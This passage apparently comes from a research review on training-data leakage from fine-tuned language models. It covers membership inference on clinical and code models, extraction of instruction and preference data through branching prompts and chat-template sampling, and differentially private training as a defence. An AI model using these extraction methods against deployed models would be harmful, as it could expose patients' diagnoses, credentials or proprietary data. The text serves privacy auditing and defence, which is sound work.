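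### A generative model trained on hospital records

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a model that answers questions about a patient's history. Llemr receives the history as a sequence of events such as laboratory tests and prescriptions. Its developers trained it on real, de-identified records from the MIMIC-IV collection. The researchers took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training set and 10,000 from its evaluation set.

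The loss attack had an AUC of 0.539 and found 1.46% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, barely better than guessing. The team then had a chatbot paraphrase every pair, since an attacker is unlikely to know the exact wording. On the paraphrased pairs, the AUC was 0.540 and the detection rate was 1.59%.

These scores don't show that Llemr is safe. The average loss was 1.962 on members and 2.216 on non-members, a far larger gap than in many fine-tuned models on which stronger attacks have succeeded. If the losses were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.539 would imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 between records. The much larger variation in question difficulty may therefore hide the difference between members and non-members. Nemecek and colleagues had the model from before fine-tuning, but their loss attacks didn't use it as a reference to correct for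 question difficulty.

The result for paraphrases may mean that Llemr learned facts about the patients and not just the wording, or that the training questions were slightly easier than the evaluation questions. Running the same attack on the earlier model would help decide between these explanations, because that model should show no difference between the two sets unless the questions themselves differ.

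### Templates, guidelines and patients

Boilerplate makes membership tests understate memorization and extraction tests overstate it. Suppose a discharge letter has 300 tokens, of which 270 are standard aftercare instructions and 30 are about the patient. Training on the letter raises the log-probability of each patient-specific token by 0.5 but has no effect on the instructions, because thousands of other letters contain them. The average gain is then only 0.05 per token, so a membership test that averages over the letter might miss it. But an extraction test that counts matching tokens could show a 90% match even if the model got every detail about the patient wrong.

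Jagannatha and colleagues noticed that their hospital records contained long standard instructions and copied passages, so nearly identical text appeared among both members and non-members. They suggest that this may partly explain why testing a patient's notes as a group didn't raise leakage as much as the theory of differential privacy allows.

An auditor could discard any passage that occurs in many patients' records, which would correctly exclude aftercare instructions but could also exclude leaked diagnoses. "HIV positive" occurs in many records and is harmless as a phrase, but it is highly sensitive next to a name because the private information is the link between the two. Similarly, a model that recommends regular blood tests for people on warfarin is repeating general knowledge from medical guidelines, but it may be leaking a record if it names someone who takes the drug.

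To test the link, an auditor can adapt COVA's correction for generic guesses, keeping the sentence fixed and changing only the name. For a detail *d*, such as a drug, the score is

$$\text{link}(d) = \log p(d\mid \text{patient's name}) - \text{average of } \log p(d\mid \text{other names})$$

If the model gives "warfarin" a probability of 0.04 after almost any name, the score is near zero and the model has only learned that the drug is common. If the probability is 0.04 after one patient's name and 0.002 after the others, the score is about 3, and that patient's record is a likely source. Names can hint at age, sex or origin, so the other names should match the patient's in these respects. The auditor should also run the test on patients outside the fine-tuning set to see how often scores this high arise by chance.

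Of these clinical studies, only the one by Lehman and colleagues tested whether a model linked patients to their conditions, and hardly anyone would now use that kind of model to write clinical text. The later studies measured whether a model had trained on a passage or could complete it. Their results are relevant to privacy, but they don't show how often a model would reveal a named patient's diagnosis.

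### Extracting Java code from StarCoder2

Source code has even more boilerplate than clinical notes, and researchers have measured its effect more directly. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, an open code model, for three epochs on 20,000 Java files from public repositories. The files had copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share them on the same terms. StarCoder2's developers had excluded such code from pretraining, and the Java dataset's creators had also removed near-duplicates of the pretraining files.

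The researchers cut the files into passages of 300 tokens and sorted them by how often they occurred in the fine-tuning set. They prompted each model with 100 tokens from a passage, always took the most probable next token, and counted a success only if the model wrote the final 50 tokens exactly. This test measures discoverable memorization, because the attacker already has part of the file. The table gives the success rate before and after fine-tuning, with 1,000 passages in each row.

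| Copies in the fine-tuning set | 3 billion | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% → 4.9% | 1.9% → 6.1% | 2.3% → 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% → 23.7% | 5.7% → 23.8% | 7.5% → 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% → 45.1% | 10.2% → 45.0% | 12.7% → 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% → 63.1% | 24.9% → 57.8% | 30.0% → 60.9% |

The highest rates, around 60%, apply only to passages with more than three copies, and the base models could already complete at least a quarter of those. For passages that occurred once, fine-tuning raised the rate by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

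Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to leaking fine-tuning data, and they recommend using larger ones. Their results support this only in the last row, where fine-tuning added 36.8 points for the smallest model and 30.9 for the largest. With one, two or three copies, fine-tuning added the most points for the largest model. A company worried about its own unique code therefore has no reason, based on these results, to expect a larger model to be safer.

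Leakage grew with every epoch. For passages with more than three copies, the smallest model's success rate was 45.9% after one epoch, 59.5% after two and 63.1% after three. The largest model's rate was 54.9%, 56.7% and 60.9%, so most of its increase came in the first epoch. Longer prompts also increased leakage. With prompts of 250 tokens instead of 100, the largest model completed 88.8% of these passages, although its base model could already complete about 41%.

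### Which kinds of code leaked

Two of the researchers hand-sorted the passages that had three copies and kept the 917 they agreed on. "Data" here means dictionaries and other structures that hold values.

| Kind of passage | Number | Completed by the 3-billion model | Completed by the 15-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence text | 284 | 65.1% | 68.7% |
| Data | 117 | 46.2% | 54.7% |
| Documentation | 291 | 35.7% | 47.1% |
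| Program logic | 223 | 25.1% | 39.5% |

The two remaining passages were test code. Licences leaked most, but they are public documents that many projects copy word for word. The smallest base model could complete 120 of the 917 passages before fine-tuning, and 107 of those were licences.

Removing the licences makes the effect of fine-tuning clearer. Of the other 633 passages, the smallest model completed 13 (2%) before fine-tuning and 215 (34%) afterwards. Licences inflated the success rate, but the model had also memorized documentation, data and program logic from the fine-tuning files.

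### What happened to the pretraining data

Fine-tuning made StarCoder2 much less likely to reproduce its pretraining code. Salerno and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 Java passages that each appeared more than three times in the pretraining data. With 100-token prompts, the largest model completed 45.5% of them before fine-tuning and 15.5% after three epochs. For the smallest model, the rate fell from 38.9% to 10.5%.

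Extraction rates fell most for licences. The smallest model could complete 68.5% of the pretraining licences before fine-tuning and 6.5% afterwards, while its rate for data passages fell from 75.6% to 18.9%. A likely reason is that the fine-tuning files all came from copyleft projects, so the model learned to continue a copyright notice with a different licence.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate for extracting pretraining code fell from 39.5% to 1.5% after one epoch of fine-tuning, then rose to 11.0% and 11.6% as training on the new files continued. The researchers had excluded the tested passages from the fine-tuning set, so the model probably still stored much of this code but had temporarily stopped producing it. Fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable way to delete sensitive pretraining data.

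### Membership tests on Python code

Ilić and colleagues ran EZ-MIA on Stable Code, a 3-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned with LoRA on Python code. The attack had an AUC of 0.893 and found 38.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, a higher share than for most of their LoRA models trained on ordinary text. Neither the regular syntax of code nor the use of an adapter prevented the attack.

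The signal again came mainly from tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted wrongly. At those positions, fine-tuning had raised the correct token's rank in 49.5% of cases for members and 40.4% for non-members. Where the top prediction was right, the figures were 7.7% and 6.3%. Brackets and keywords are easy to predict in any program, so an attack can ignore most of them and lose little signal.

### Duplicates and credentials

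Duplicated files can make a membership attack look weaker than it is, as quoted text may have done with the Enron emails. If an experimenter randomly splits a collection of code into 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and 100 of the non-members are copies of training files, those copies alone can account for all the false positives allowed at a 1% rate. Copied passages in hospital notes have the same effect.

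Removing duplicates before the split keeps copies of training passages out of the non-member set, but it also removes the passages most likely to leak. An audit should therefore keep the duplicates that the real training set contains and remove only the non-members that match them. Splitting by project or patient keeps related files together, though members and non-members may then differ in style.

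Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, need a separate test. While sorting the StarCoder2 passages, the researchers found many names, email addresses and GitHub links, but they didn't measure how many credentials the models revealed. The overall success rate is a poor substitute because a random key of 40 hexadecimal characters contains 160 bits of information, while the next line of a familiar licence contains almost none for a model that has learned the licence.

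Approximate matching is also misleading for keys, because a passage with one wrong character in the key would score as nearly perfect even though the key wouldn't work. A better test is to plant random keys as canaries and repeat some of them, since developers often copy the same settings between files.

### Comparing the two domains

Source code tends to repeat exact text across files, which helps an attacker who prompts with the beginning of a passage. Hospital notes repeat standard instructions word for word, but they repeat the facts about a patient in varied wording. Patients in the study by Lehman and colleagues averaged about 45 notes each. From that many notes, a model could learn a patient's illnesses without memorizing any one sentence, so counting copied passages could miss the leak.

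Rarity increases the risk in both domains, but it doesn't make every attack easier. Patients with unusual combinations of diagnoses were easier to identify as members. In the StarCoder2 experiments, unique passages, which a company would most want to protect, were the hardest to extract.

The harm also differs between clinical text and source code. Membership alone can harm a patient by revealing a diagnosis. For example, one of the private hospital collections that Jagannatha and colleagues used contained only people with cardiovascular disease or cancer. For a software company, membership matters less than recovery of the code itself, unless the question is whether a developer trained on code without permission. A leaked access key can do immediate damage because an attacker can test it at once, but its owner can cancel it, which isn't possible with a leaked diagnosis.

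## Leakage of instruction and preference data

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it on instructions with example answers, pairs of answers that people have compared, and problems with checkable solutions. Many developers treat this data as a trade secret, and some of it comes from real users' conversations. The amount a model can leak depends on the training method, because only some methods make the model more likely to produce the exact words in the data.

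### Which tokens carry loss

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is an instruction and a response, and the loss usually covers only the response. With this loss, the model is not directly trained to predict a phone number that appears only in the instruction. The risk of leakage is higher for details in the response, which is where Furukawa and Oprea put their invented patients' details.

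Preference data consists of a prompt *x*, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the target model on both responses:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_T(y_w\mid x)}{p_R(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_T(y_l\mid x)}{p_R(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_T$ is the target model's probability and $p_R$ is a reference model's, where the reference is usually the same model before preference training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

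In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model on the same pairs to score responses the way people would. The target model writes its own responses to a set of prompts, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The target model never trains on the chosen and rejected responses themselves.

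In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the final answer is right, so there is no need for a reward model. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each problem and gives every token in a response the weight

$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight responses are right, tokens in the right responses get a weight of +1.73 and tokens in the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the problem at that step.

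| Training method | Private data | Text that training makes more or less probable |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Instructions and responses | The responses |
| DPO | Prompts with chosen and rejected responses | Both responses, in opposite directions |
| RLHF with PPO | The same pairs, plus prompts | The model's own responses |
| RLVR | Problems and their final answers | The model's own responses |

### Extracting responses from partial instructions

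An attacker might know part of an instruction, perhaps from a redacted conversation shared online, and want the response that the developer paid an expert to write. Li and Wang (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, first tried asking for the response directly. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on AlpacaGPT4, a popular instruction dataset, and gave the model 10,000 queries. None of its responses matched the training data exactly.

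One wrong token can change the rest of a response. If the training response begins with Python code and the model begins with "Here's", everything after that is likely to differ. When Li and Wang gave the model the true text up to each position in 100 responses, it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would write 50 correct tokens in a row about once in 11,000 attempts.

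The paper takes the 83% as evidence that the model retains its training data, but the figure is weak evidence without the same measurement on held-out responses.

Their attack, Differentiated Data Extraction (DDE), looks for places where the response might have gone another way:

1. Ask the target model for its most probable response, and mark up to ten tokens to which it gave a probability below 0.8.
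2. At each marked token, make the model use its second choice instead and continue from there. This produces a set of alternative responses, or branches.
3. Have the base model continue from the same points.
4. Keep two of the target model's branches: the one most similar on average to the base model's branches, and the one least similar to the target's other branches.

The first branch is meant to catch examples that the target model learned poorly, and the second is meant to catch examples it learned well. DDE compares the generated texts themselves, unlike membership tests based on the likelihood ratio.

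Li and Wang tested DDE on code and maths datasets, fine-tuning on 3,000 examples from each. They measured success with BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attacker knows | Attacker wants | Code: direct | Code: DDE | Maths: direct | Maths: DDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | Response | 0.651 | 0.676 | 0.390 | 0.445 |
| 25% of the instruction's words | Response | 0.569 | 0.614 | 0.227 | 0.296 |
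| Whole response | Instruction | 0.388 | 0.433 | 0.181 | 0.227 |

Across all settings, DDE's scores were 9.96% higher in relative terms than direct extraction's. Recovering an instruction from its response is harder because many questions share an answer, just as many different sums equal 42.

The attack doesn't need the exact base model. In a smaller test on the maths data, DDE scored 0.465 BLEU with the target's own base model and 0.463 with Gemma, an unrelated model. Part of DDE's gain may come from having more candidates, since direct extraction got only one query for each branch that DDE kept. Comparing DDE with a version that picks two branches at random would show how much the selection rule adds.

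The high scores for code also need a baseline. An instruction that specifies a class name and its functions leaves little choice in how to write the code, so a model could score well on an instruction it had never seen. Li and Wang compared extraction methods with each other but did not compare training instructions with held-out ones. Their results show that DDE gets closer to the training text than a direct query does, but they don't show how much of that text the model memorized.

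In a second test, the attacker uses the stolen data to train a competing model. Models trained on DDE's output scored on average 9.41% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the output of direct queries. Training a competing model this way can work even if the output contains no memorized text, since training on another model's answers is a standard way to copy its abilities.

DDE needs token probabilities, so Li and Wang checked whether 14 companies that sell access to language models provide them. In early 2025, 13 documented the feature, but only eight, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Together AI, returned the probabilities. Google and Anthropic did not return them. Such a survey dates quickly and may not cover every service a company offers. Furukawa and Oprea, for example, later obtained probabilities from a fine-tuned Gemini model.

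### Sampling from the chat template

An attacker with a model's weights may be able to extract instruction data without already having any of it. Chat models expect conversations in a fixed format called the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns start. Developers usually introduce these markers only after pretraining, so Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that a model given only the opening of the template would write text like its instruction data.

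They tested this on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose developers had published all 939,000 of its SFT examples. The team gave the model the marker that opens a user's turn, let it write both the question and the answer, and repeated this a million times. They then searched the SFT data for the closest match to each sample.

They compared texts using an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They counted a sample as memorized if its similarity to a training example was at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples at different scores.

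The team conservatively estimates that string comparison misses at least 90% of the matches that embeddings find. For example, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A training example has the same question and the same right answer but different wrong options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while a standard measure based on character edits gave 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9.

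Barbero and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples, after filtering them with Gemini 2.5. The resulting model averaged 0.497 across eight benchmarks, compared with 0.509 for a model trained on the original data. It did better on school maths problems (0.785 against 0.738) but much worse on following precise instructions (0.503 against 0.662).

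They also attacked Open-Reasoner-Zero, a Qwen 2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning on public maths problems. When given the opening of its template, the model wrote a problem, reasoning and an answer. Some of the problems were word-for-word copies of training problems, including one about dividing a polynomial. This surprised the researchers because reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to write its prompts. Training had also made many of the training problems more probable, in some cases raising their probability from about 10⁻¹¹ under the base model to about 10⁻⁵.

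The team also trained their own model on 57,000 problems, extracted the same number of new problems from it, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The second model performed nearly as well as the first on four maths benchmarks.

### Close matches and memorization

Like the names recovered from court cases, a close match may come from fine-tuning, earlier training or chance. Chance is a real possibility because the search made about 940 billion comparisons and kept only the best score for each sample. If a dataset contains thousands of problems about train speeds, a new problem of the same kind will be close to one of them.

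Some of the matches are hard to explain as coincidence. In the multiple-choice example, the training text had lost its superscripts, so 12³ × 6⁴ appears as "(12)3 x 64". The model's explanation has the same error. A model that had only learned what such questions look like would be unlikely to produce the same numbers with the same mistake.

But even this example may not have come from fine-tuning. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was much more likely to reproduce examples when similar ones appeared in its earlier training data. If OLMo 2's developers followed the usual practice of computing the SFT loss only on responses, fine-tuning didn't directly train the model to write the questions.

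The main baseline was the same model prompted with only the marker that starts a document. Its average similarity was 0.857, compared with 0.892 for the template. This confirms that the template steers the model towards its SFT data, but the baseline can't detect memorization because the model had trained on that data in both cases.

A held-out set would show whether the model reproduces particular SFT examples or has learned only their general distribution. A researcher could randomly divide the SFT data into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together, train on one half, and search both for matches with the model's samples. If the model had learned only the general distribution, each half would match about the same number of samples. If 900 samples matched the training half and 100 matched the held-out half, roughly 800 of the matches would be due to training on those particular examples.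 Running the same search on samples from the model before SFT would show how many matches came from earlier training.

This control is unnecessary for the retraining results, which measure a different harm. A company loses its advantage if a competitor can generate equally useful data, whether or not the examples are copies, while a person whose conversation is in the dataset is harmed only by copies.

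### Preference pairs and DPO

Since DPO changes the probabilities of both responses in a pair, an attacker can look for both changes. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built a membership test called PREMIA on this idea. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, the score is

$$\rho(y) = \frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

A high score suggests that *y* was a chosen response in the training data, and a low score that it was a rejected one. For a whole pair, the score is the difference:

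$$\Delta\rho = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$$

If training makes a chosen response 1.5 times as probable and the rejected one 0.4 times as probable, the pair scores 1.1, the difference between the two ratios. A pair outside the training data might have ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 and so score only 0.2.

Feng and colleagues used LoRA to train several models on Stack Exchange questions, where the chosen answer had more votes, and on film reviews, where the chosen text was more positive. The table gives the AUC for the whole pair.

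| Model | Stack Exchange: DPO | Stack Exchange: PPO | Film reviews: DPO | Film reviews: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

Testing the pair is considerably more powerful than testing either response alone. For Mistral on Stack Exchange, the attack had an AUC of 0.80 on chosen responses alone and 0.76 on rejected ones. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so a pair can be clearly detectable even if the likelihood of one response barely changes.

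PPO had low leakage scores without producing a worse model. On Stack Exchange, the PPO version of Mistral had a higher average reward than the DPO version (−0.77 against −1.04). The film reviews probably leaked less because the task is easy. Mistral could tell chosen from rejected texts with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of an epoch, so learning individual pairs would have improved its accuracy little.

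Feng and colleagues report only AUCs, not detection rates at a low false-positive rate. Their test sets may also be slightly mismatched. On Mistral before preference training, the attack had an AUC of 0.61 for rejected responses. It should have been about 0.5 if the model hadn't seen the data. But a mismatch of that size couldn't produce the gap between 0.93 and 0.52.

### Text that passes through a reward model

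*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a study done at Google, used 6,554 synthetic Python programs to test whether a model will reproduce its preference data. An example counted as memorized only if the trained model completed it almost exactly (within an edit distance of 10%) and a control model that hadn't trained on the programs did not. The chat-template study lacks this control.

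Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, memorized 17.6% of one set of programs when it was fine-tuned on them directly. When the same programs were used to train the reward model instead, the final model memorized 0.9%. A second set was planted with made-up file paths containing people's names, such as a folder belonging to "MeganCollins". The directly fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in half of its completions, while the model trained by RLHF, with a reward model that favoured the paths, never reproduced them.

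A reward is a single number for a whole response, so to learn a file path from rewards, the model would first have to write something close to it by chance and then receive a high score. The reward model, however, trained directly on the pairs. Pappu and colleagues found that reward models that had trained on the second set scored its good and bad examples very differently, while one that hadn't gave them similar scores. A developer who publishes a reward model may therefore expose pairs that the chat model doesn't reveal.

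Learning directly from preferences led to much higher memorization rates for whole programs than RLHF did. The team trained two Gemma models with IPO, a method closely related to DPO, and the models memorized 18.2% and 19.5% of the first set. The RLHF model was Gemini Nano, so the comparison isn't exact, but the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. However, the IPO models memorized only 0.6% of the planted paths, so direct preference training doesn't expose every kind of text equally.

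RLHF also doesn't remove everything a model memorized earlier. Of 319 programs that Gemini Nano had memorized in ordinary fine-tuning, 43% to 47% were still memorized after RLHF. How often the model reproduced the planted paths depended more on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a strong penalty, it reproduced them as often as before (54.8%), and with a weak one, the rate fell to 12.6%.

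The prompts used in reinforcement learning leaked very little. After 70 epochs, the model could complete fewer than 0.5% of them from their first 50 tokens. This is consistent with the copied problems from Open-Reasoner-Zero, since a small share of a large dataset can still be many examples, and Qwen may have seen some of the problems in pretraining.

### Membership in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

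Loss-based tests can fail completely on models trained with RLVR. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained Qwen2-7B on competition maths problems using either SFT or RLVR, then ran the loss attack on the reference solutions for 64 members and 64 non-members. The AUC was 0.661 after one epoch of SFT and 0.908 after two. After RLVR with the same number of exposures, it was 0.493 and 0.494.

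By the end of RLVR training, the loss had risen by 0.56 on both members' and non-members' solutions. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it gave the model no incentive to reproduce the wording of a particular solution. The result also suggests checking whether held-out problems became more probable under Open-Reasoner-Zero. If they did, the rise in the probability of its training problems would be weak evidence of memorization.

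The model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. With so few problems, the size of the gap between the two groups is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points.

In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present DIBA, an attack that infers membership from how training changes a model. The auditor has the trained model and its earlier version each answer a problem several times. A classifier then combines each model's accuracy with measures of how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved on its own answers.

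DIBA had AUCs between 0.713 and 0.835 against Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, while the likelihood-based attacks scored between about 0.50 and 0.65. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, DIBA found 7.3% to 15.4% of members and the others found at most 1.6%. The test sets had only about 500 problems, so these detection rates are uncertain. The researchers also trained DIBA's classifier on problems whose membership they knew. An outsider would have to train it on a substitute model, and Liu and colleagues report AUCs above 0.7 when the substitute data and training method are well chosen.

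Other tests look for repetitiveness, because RLVR tends to narrow the model's answers to a few successful approaches. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, have the model solve a problem, then show it the solution and ask for a different one. If the model's uncertainty about the next token rises and falls in very similar patterns in both answers, it probably trained on the problem. This method improved the AUC by up to 30% over earlier attacks, which performed close to chance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, need only generated text. They sample many answers to the same problem and measure how many edits separate them, since answers to training problems tend to form tight clusters.

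All of these tests depend on changes that training made to how the model handles a problem. Liu and colleagues found that DIBA had AUCs of 0.765 to 0.937 on problems where accuracy had room to change, but only 0.485 to 0.551 on problems that the model always solved before and after training. GRPO gives those problems a weight of zero, so training on them barely changes the model. The owner of a private problem set who suspects that a developer trained on it should therefore test the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve.

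## Trials of defences

A developer who has to fine-tune on private records can clean the data first, limit what the model learns from each record, or restrict what the finished model returns. Using LoRA or stopping training early usually reduces leakage too, but how much is hard to predict. Only differentially private training puts a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn, and at settings common in practice that limit is too loose to rule out much leakage.

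### How differentially private training works

Differential privacy compares two training runs, one on a dataset *D* and one on *D*′, which differs from *D* in a single record. Training is private if both runs are about equally likely to produce any given kind of model. Formally, for every set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{train}(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{train}(D')\in S]+\delta$$

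A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The small number δ allows for rare failures, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

The standard method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes every training step:

1. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
2. Clip each gradient by shrinking it to length *C* if it is longer than that.
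3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise.
4. Divide by the batch size *B* and update the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total of ε.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of record *i* and σ sets the amount of noise, the update uses

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise helps hide a movement of that size. With *C* = 1, an unusual letter with a gradient of length 8 keeps an eighth of its effect, while a routine letter with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps all of it. Surprising tokens such as surnames produce large gradients, so clipping tends to weaken the records that stand out most.

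Every training step uses the private data again, so the total ε grows during training. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this property, called composition, and a second one called post-processing invariance. The second means that an attacker cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless they go back to the private data, however many prompts they send and even if they inspect every weight of the finished model.

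### What the guarantee rules out

Let *S* be the set of models for which an attack would flag a certain record as a member. If the record was in the training data, the probability of getting such a model is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. The definition then becomes a limit on membership inference:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{FPR}+\delta$$

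Under differential privacy, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most e^ε × 1% of members, plus δ. This limit is about 2.7% plus δ at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which permits any detection rate. Swapping the two datasets that the definition compares lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

The definition also limits the AUC, to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ if δ is negligible.

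| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.731 |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.982 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

If researchers measure little leakage at ε = 8, their result applies only to the attacks they tried. The differential privacy guarantee at that level would still allow a stronger attack to identify nearly everyone in the training data.

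### Private training in practice

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large with differential privacy for four epochs and repeated their attacks on people's names. They used ε = 8, which is close to the values Apple and Google have used in deployed systems. The table shows the attacks' success rates with and without private training.

| Dataset | Extraction | Reconstruction | Inference, 100 candidates |
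|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% → 3.0% | 18.3% → 0.55% | 70.1% → 8.3% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% → 2.3% | 12.7% → 0.55% | 50.5% → 3.8% |
| Health-care reviews | 13.6% → 6.5% | 1.7% → 0.35% | 28.3% → 4.3% |

Private training removed most of the leakage from the court cases but only about half of the extraction from the health-care reviews. The 3% still extracted from the court cases may include some guesses. Larger models leaked more names without protection, but with private training extraction stayed at about 3% for all three sizes tested. The private models never revealed a name that occurred only once in the data. Private training raised perplexity on the court cases from 9 to 14.

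Membership inference has held up better against larger models. The SPV-MIA paper tested its attack on LLaMA after differentially private fine-tuning with LoRA. On WikiText, the AUC fell from 0.951 without protection to 0.875 at ε = 60, 0.832 at ε = 30 and 0.785 at ε = 15. On the two news datasets, it was still about 0.77 at ε = 15.

The same attack did much worse in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025), which fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on AG News with four methods. Without protection, the attack's AUC was 0.978 for full fine-tuning, above 0.8 for LoRA, and around 0.6 for prefix tuning and P-tuning. With differentially private training, it fell to about 0.58 for all four, and lowering ε further made little difference.

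Du and colleagues note that 0.58 is well below the ceiling at ε = 1 and suggest that current attacks may be too weak. But the ceiling covers even the worst possible record, so typical records should leak less. The AUC also hardly changes with ε, which may partly reflect a small difference between the members, which came from the AG News training set, and the non-members, which came from its test set. Running the attack on a model trained on neither set would settle this.

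Under private training, full fine-tuning and LoRA kept fairly low perplexity, but prefix tuning became so much worse that Du and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that the added noise does more damage when a method relies on few trained parameters.

Differentially private training can cause a large loss of quality even at a loose privacy setting. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, ordinary fine-tuning lowered GPT-2's perplexity on its training notes to 7.7. A private run with a target of ε = 8 left it at 26.6, compared with 26.7 on held-out notes. The similar perplexity on training and held-out notes is a good sign for privacy, but the model had also learned much less about clinical notes. The gap between 7.7 and 26.6 somewhat overstates the loss of quality, because the 7.7 is partly due to memorization.

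For preference data, training on differentially private synthetic examples may work better than adding noise to the alignment step. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies the membership test of Feng and colleagues to models trained with DPO on Open Assistant conversations. Private fine-tuning did not sufficiently stop the attack. When the developer first generated synthetic pairs under differential privacy and trained only on those, the attack's success was close to guessing, probably because the final model was not trained on any real pairs.

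### Similarity to the pretraining data

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If the base model memorized someone's email in pretraining, adding noise during fine-tuning doesn't remove it. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning data is also easier to detect when it resembles the pretraining data.

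The study fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on text from the model's pretraining set, on held-out text from the same sources, and on two unfamiliar datasets, SAMSum (chats with summaries) and German Wikipedia articles. It kept validation loss similar across tuning methods, which many earlier comparisons had not done. One attack used a shadow model, fine-tuned in the same way on a different part of the data, and another used the base model as its reference. The table gives the AUC averaged over full fine-tuning, head-only tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning.

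| Fine-tuning data | Shadow model, ε = 8 | Shadow model, ε = 0.1 | Base model, ε = 8 | Base model, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books used in pretraining | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Held-out books | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Held-out GitHub code | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Held-out Enron emails | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| SAMSum | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

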